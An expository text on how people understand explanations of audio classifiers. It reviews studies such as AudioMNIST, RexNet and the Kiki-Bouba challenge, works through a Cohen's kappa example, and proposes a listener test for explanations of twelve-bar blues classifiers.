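Whether people understand an explanation depends partly on its form. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes that many explanations of audio models are still visual or numerical. It describes an exception, the work that introduced AudioMNIST, a dataset of 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits.

AudioMNIST trained networks to identify the spoken digit or the speaker's sex from either the waveform or the spectrogram. It explained the networks' decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score for a label and divides it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every number in the input has a share. These shares are usually shown as a coloured picture called a heatmap, but AudioMNIST also turned them into sound. In a user study, people interpreted the audible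 heatmaps better than the visual ones.

That is a plausible result for speech, since most people have years of practice at hearing words and none at reading spectrograms. But the result concerns how to present an explanation, and a false set of shares would be just as easy to hear. The researchers examined the cause separately, using the shares to form hypotheses about which features the networks relied on, then manipulating the recordings to test those hypotheses.

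The advantage of sound may also be smaller for music. A spoken digit is one short word, but a listener who hears three highlighted fragments of a 24-second chorus would have to work out which bars they came from. A picture marked in bars could make that easier.

### Explanations of emotion in a voice

Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, compared several forms of explanation for vocal emotion. Their network, RexNet, chooses one of eight emotions for a recording of an actor speaking a sentence. It can contrast that emotion with another in three ways:

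- A *colour bar* above the words marks the moments that mattered for the chosen emotion, with less weight on moments that also mattered for the other.
- A *comparison recording* has the same actor speaking the same words with the other emotion.
- A list of *cues* gives the differences between the two recordings in shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and pauses. Each cue is higher, lower or similar.

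Zhang and Lim had planned to generate the comparison recordings by altering the original clip. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7 per cent of the generated clips, so the listeners heard real recordings instead.

The first of their two user studies had fourteen participants from a university mailing list. Each labelled three clips while thinking aloud, and could revise each label after seeing the network's answer and any explanation. Many found the comparison recordings intuitive, but some misread or disputed the other explanations. One took the colour bar to show the rise and fall of the speaker's voice. Another disagreed with the network's explanation that a happy clip and a surprised clip had similar speaking rates. Participants also relied on changes in tone, such as a questioning rise on the last word, which none of the six cues covered.

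For the second study, Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 14 who never played a clip. They assigned each person to one of five groups, four with explanations and one without. Participants practised on eight clips, learning the right answer after each, and then labelled sixteen more in the main trials, where they saw the explanation but not the network's label. They could divide their answer among several emotions, and the main measure was the confidence they placed on the right one.

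| Explanation | Better answers than with none? | More helpful than none, according to participants? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour bar | no | marginally (*p* = 0.044) |
| Comparison recording | marginally (*p* = 0.016) | yes |
| Comparison recording and cues | yes (*p* = 0.0007) | yes |
| All three | no | yes |

Zhang and Lim counted a result as significant only if *p* was below 0.005, because they were making many comparisons. Participants who received all three explanations rated them as helpful, but their answers did not improve. No one in that group described using several explanations together, and Zhang and Lim suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed participants. Participants were equally confident in all five groups, so their confidence and ratings would not have shown which explanation worked best. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, a study of image explanations,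 records people's errors and reaction times as well as their ratings.

Zhang and Lim hid the network's label because participants in a pilot study had sometimes copied it without studying the explanation. They describe the task as a test of whether people could simulate the network. But they used only clips that the network had labelled correctly, so a participant could get full marks by recognising the emotion in the voice and ignoring the explanation. Some participants, including one who wrote "I trust my own instincts," said they did ignore it.

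The study therefore shows that a comparison recording with cues can help people recognise an emotion, but not that it helped them understand the network. Hearing the same actor speak angrily makes anger easier to recognise, whatever the network relied on. Clips that the network got wrong could have shown whether participants understood the network or only recognised the emotion. If the network labelled a sad clip "calm", a participant who had learned how it worked would answer "calm", and one who judged by ear would answer "sad".

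### Explanation as communication

The participant who misread the colour bar would have drawn a false conclusion even if the bar was entirely faithful. Cros Vila and Sturm (2025), in *(Mis)Communicating with our AI Systems*, argue that research on explaining AI has yet to consider *miscommunication*, the failure to convey or interpret an explanation accurately. They treat an explanation as a message from a sender, the AI system, to a receiver, the person. The exchange has three steps:

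1. The sender encodes its behaviour as an explanation, using a method such as LIME.
2. The receiver decodes the explanation by working out what it means.
3. The receiver restates it in their own terms and checks whether the system behaves that way. The result is feedback, which can correct the receiver's understanding.

Each step relies on *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the two sides share. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) traces the idea to Clark and Brennan's work on conversation. When one blues player tells another, "It goes to the four in bar 5", both know that "the four" is the IV chord and which bar is bar 1. A mask over bar 5 has no such agreed meaning, so a musician may think the IV chord mattered when the classifier responded to a loud guitar note in the same bar.

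Feedback can expose the misunderstanding. The musician restates the explanation as "the label needs the IV chord in bar 5", then has the guitarist play the I chord there at the same volume. If the label doesn't change, either the mask was wrong or the musician misread it. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* also reports Brennan's observation that poor feedback often forces people to do laborious checks. This applies to audio classifiers because each check requires a new recording.

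### Kiki and Bouba

Feedback is easiest to study when the researcher already knows what the model relies on. For *The Kiki-Bouba Challenge*, Sturm and Collins (2014) wrote programs that compose two kinds of music, Kiki and Bouba. Kiki is fast and percussive, with passages that speed up and then break into chaos. Bouba is a slow, echoing chorale with a regular system of harmony. The programs define both kinds exactly, so the correct label and the reasons for it are not in dispute.

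Sturm and Collins then built a classifier that used none of those reasons. It counted *zero crossings*, the points where the waveform passes through zero, in slices of about 46 milliseconds. It calculated the mean and variance of these counts over windows of about three seconds, and gave each window the label of the most similar window in its training data. Its answer was the majority label among the first ten windows. After training on 250 recordings of each kind, it labelled all 500 test recordings correctly.

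They nevertheless rejected it as a solution. Zero crossings are somewhat related to how the music sounds, but people describe music by its key, tempo and timbre. A system that had learned the two styles should also recognise that the twelve-bar blues form is characteristic of neither.

Cros Vila and Sturm tried out their account of communication on this classifier. They imagined explaining the classifier to developers who wanted to know how much to trust it. The developers initially hypothesized that it relied on musical content, and an explanation that named musical features would support that hypothesis.

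To produce an explanation, Cros Vila and Sturm trained a regression tree, a simpler model, to imitate the classifier's output, which runs from 0 for Kiki to 1 for Bouba. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to measurements of the recording, including tempo, how regularly notes began, how noise-like the sound was, and how often the waveform crossed zero. For one Kiki recording, the regularity of the notes and the noisiness of the sound mattered most in the tree.

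The tree was as accurate as the classifier, so a developer might well have believed the explanation. Cros Vila and Sturm tested it by stretching recordings in time, which changed the regularity of the notes. The tree's prediction changed, but the classifier still predicted "Kiki", so the features in the explanation were the wrong ones.

The tree could imitate the classifier so well because Kiki and Bouba differ in almost every respect. Rhythm, harmony, timbre or echo alone could separate them, so two models could agree on every ordinary recording while using different features. The same could happen with the blues if every twelve-bar recording in a collection had the same guitar tone and no other recording did. A simple model based on chords would then agree with a classifier based on guitar tone on every recording.

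It also matters that Cros Vila and Sturm ran the altered recordings through both models. The tree responded as they expected, so they had read it correctly, and the fault lay in using it to explain the classifier. Other combinations of results would mean something else:

| The tree responds as the listener expected | The classifier responds as the listener expected | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
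| yes | yes | the explanation holds for this change |
| yes | no | the listener read the tree correctly, but the tree misdescribes the classifier |
| no | yes | the listener misread the tree and was right about the classifier by luck |
| no | no | the listener misread the tree, which may still describe the classifier |

A listener who tested only the classifier couldn't tell the second row from the fourth. The difference matters in practice because a false explanation needs a better method, while a misunderstood one may only need a clearer display.

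Cros Vila and Sturm applied a version of LIME to a program that estimated the tempo of a recording of Tchaikovsky's "Dance of the Sugar Plum Fairy" at about 108 beats per minute. LIME highlighted four regions of the spectrogram, which suggested that the program relied mostly on frequencies above 2,048 hertz. The regions did not show where the beats fell. When the program received only the highlighted sound, its estimate rose to about 123 beats per minute, so those regions were not enough to produce the original answer.

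These examples support the case for feedback, but they don't show how well ordinary listeners would use it. Cros Vila and Sturm acted as the receiver themselves, and they already knew how the Kiki-Bouba classifier worked. They acknowledge that good feedback is difficult to design, and that user studies still need to compare this back-and-forth process with one-way explanation.

They also acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with conversation. A person who explains something wants to be understood and can rephrase it when the listener looks confused. A classifier has no such intention, so the listener may imagine one, along with the reason they expected to hear. *Mind the Gap!* (2023) goes further and argues that an explaining program can only simulate communication. The feedback step doesn't depend on whether that is true, because a musician can change a chord and check the label without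 assuming that the classifier meant anything by its explanation.

### How often two musicians agree

When musicians judge whether an explanation gives an acceptable reason, they won't always agree. Suppose two musicians judge the same 100 explanations:

| | Second musician accepts | Second musician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First musician accepts | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| First musician rejects | 15 | 20 | 35 |
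| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The two listeners agree on 70 of the 100 explanations, so their raw agreement is 0.70. Some of that agreement could be chance, because each listener accepts 65 per cent of the explanations. If they did so at random, they would both accept 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 of the explanations and both reject 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, so their expected agreement would be 0.545.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

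κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.155 / 0.455 = 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These musicians achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 explanations, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.14 to 0.54.

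Kappa depends on how often the musicians accept explanations. If both accepted 68, both rejected 2 and each alone accepted 15 of the other 30, raw agreement would still be 0.70. But each would accept 83 per cent, so chance agreement would be about 0.72 and kappa would be −0.06. Kappa can easily fall this low with a language model that names the right chords almost every time, because the musicians have few bad explanations to reject. A checker should therefore publish the full table as well as kappa.

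The pattern of disagreement can help explain a low kappa. In the example, each musician accepts 15 explanations that the other rejects, so neither is stricter overall. They may have heard different chords, or they may disagree about whether "IV enters in bar 5" is enough by itself. If one musician had accepted all 30 disputed explanations, kappa would be 0.40, and a clearer rule about how much an explanation must include might resolve most of the disagreement.

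High agreement would make the musicians' verdict on plausibility more reliable, but it would not bear on the cause.

### A listener test for the twelve-bar blues

A test for the twelve-bar blues needs two groups of people, because judging a reason and predicting a model require different skills.

The first group should be musicians who can follow a twelve-bar form by ear. The checker could screen them with a short test of whether they can tell "Now's the Time" from "Hey Joe", and an ordinary blues from one with its first two phrases swapped. At least two musicians should judge each explanation, without discussing it, so that the checker can calculate how closely they agree.

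The second group should resemble the people who will use the explanations, whether or not they are musicians. They need to be able to hear the changes in the altered recordings and understand the format of the explanation. Zhang and Lim screened participants by testing their audio equipment, hearing and ability to read the explanations. No one who built the model should be in either group, since they may already know what it relies on.

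The checker controls what each group learns at each stage:

| Task | What people receive | What the checker hides |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians give their own reason | the recording | the model's label and the explanation |
| Musicians judge the explanation | the recording, the label and the explanation | where the explanation came from, and the other musicians' answers |
| Second group predicts the model's response | the original and altered recordings, the original label and, for some, an explanation | the model's response to the altered recordings |

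Some of the explanations should be decoys, such as one taken from a different song or one that wrongly puts the IV chord in bar 3. If musicians accept decoys as readily as real explanations, they probably aren't checking the explanations against the recording.

The checker should divide the second group into people who receive the real explanation, a decoy explanation or no explanation. Each person should stay in the same condition throughout, because someone who has learned from an explanation can't act as though they had never seen it. They should also get no feedback until they have made all their predictions, because they could otherwise learn how the model behaves from its responses.

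The altered recordings can be the four versions from the paired test, but the checker should report their results separately. A listener who thinks the label depends on the chords and one who thinks it depends on guitar tone both expect it to survive a new key and harmless cuts. They disagree only about new instruments and the broken form. For classifier B, a listener who believed the chord explanation would be right about those two versions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent over all four. A listener who believed the guitar-tone explanation would be right about the same two versions 91 per cent of the time. The new key and harmless cuts are still useful because they help identify people who assume that every change will remove the label.

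The test must also include recordings that the model labelled wrongly. Suppose classifier B labels 100 recordings "twelve-bar blues", but 20 of them are rock songs with a similar guitar tone. A text generator explains every label by listing the chords of the basic progression. If the test includes only the 80 correctly labelled recordings, and they all use that progression, the musicians may accept every explanation. In the 20 rock songs, they can hear that the band isn't playing those chords.

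When a label is wrong, acceptance counts against the explanation. Nothing in the recordings justifies calling the rock songs twelve-bar blues, so if musicians accept an explanation of that label, the explanation has misled them.

The prediction task also works when the model is wrong. If the model mislabels a rock song as "twelve-bar blues", listeners can predict whether the song will lose that label when other instruments play it. For a blues that the model missed, such as "Now's the Time", they can predict whether adding a guitar will make the model apply the label.

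If a model labels 95 per cent of recordings correctly, a random sample of 100 will include only about five mistakes. The checker should include more, perhaps by using 50 correct and 50 wrong decisions, and report the results for each group separately, because an average over both would describe a model that is wrong half the time.
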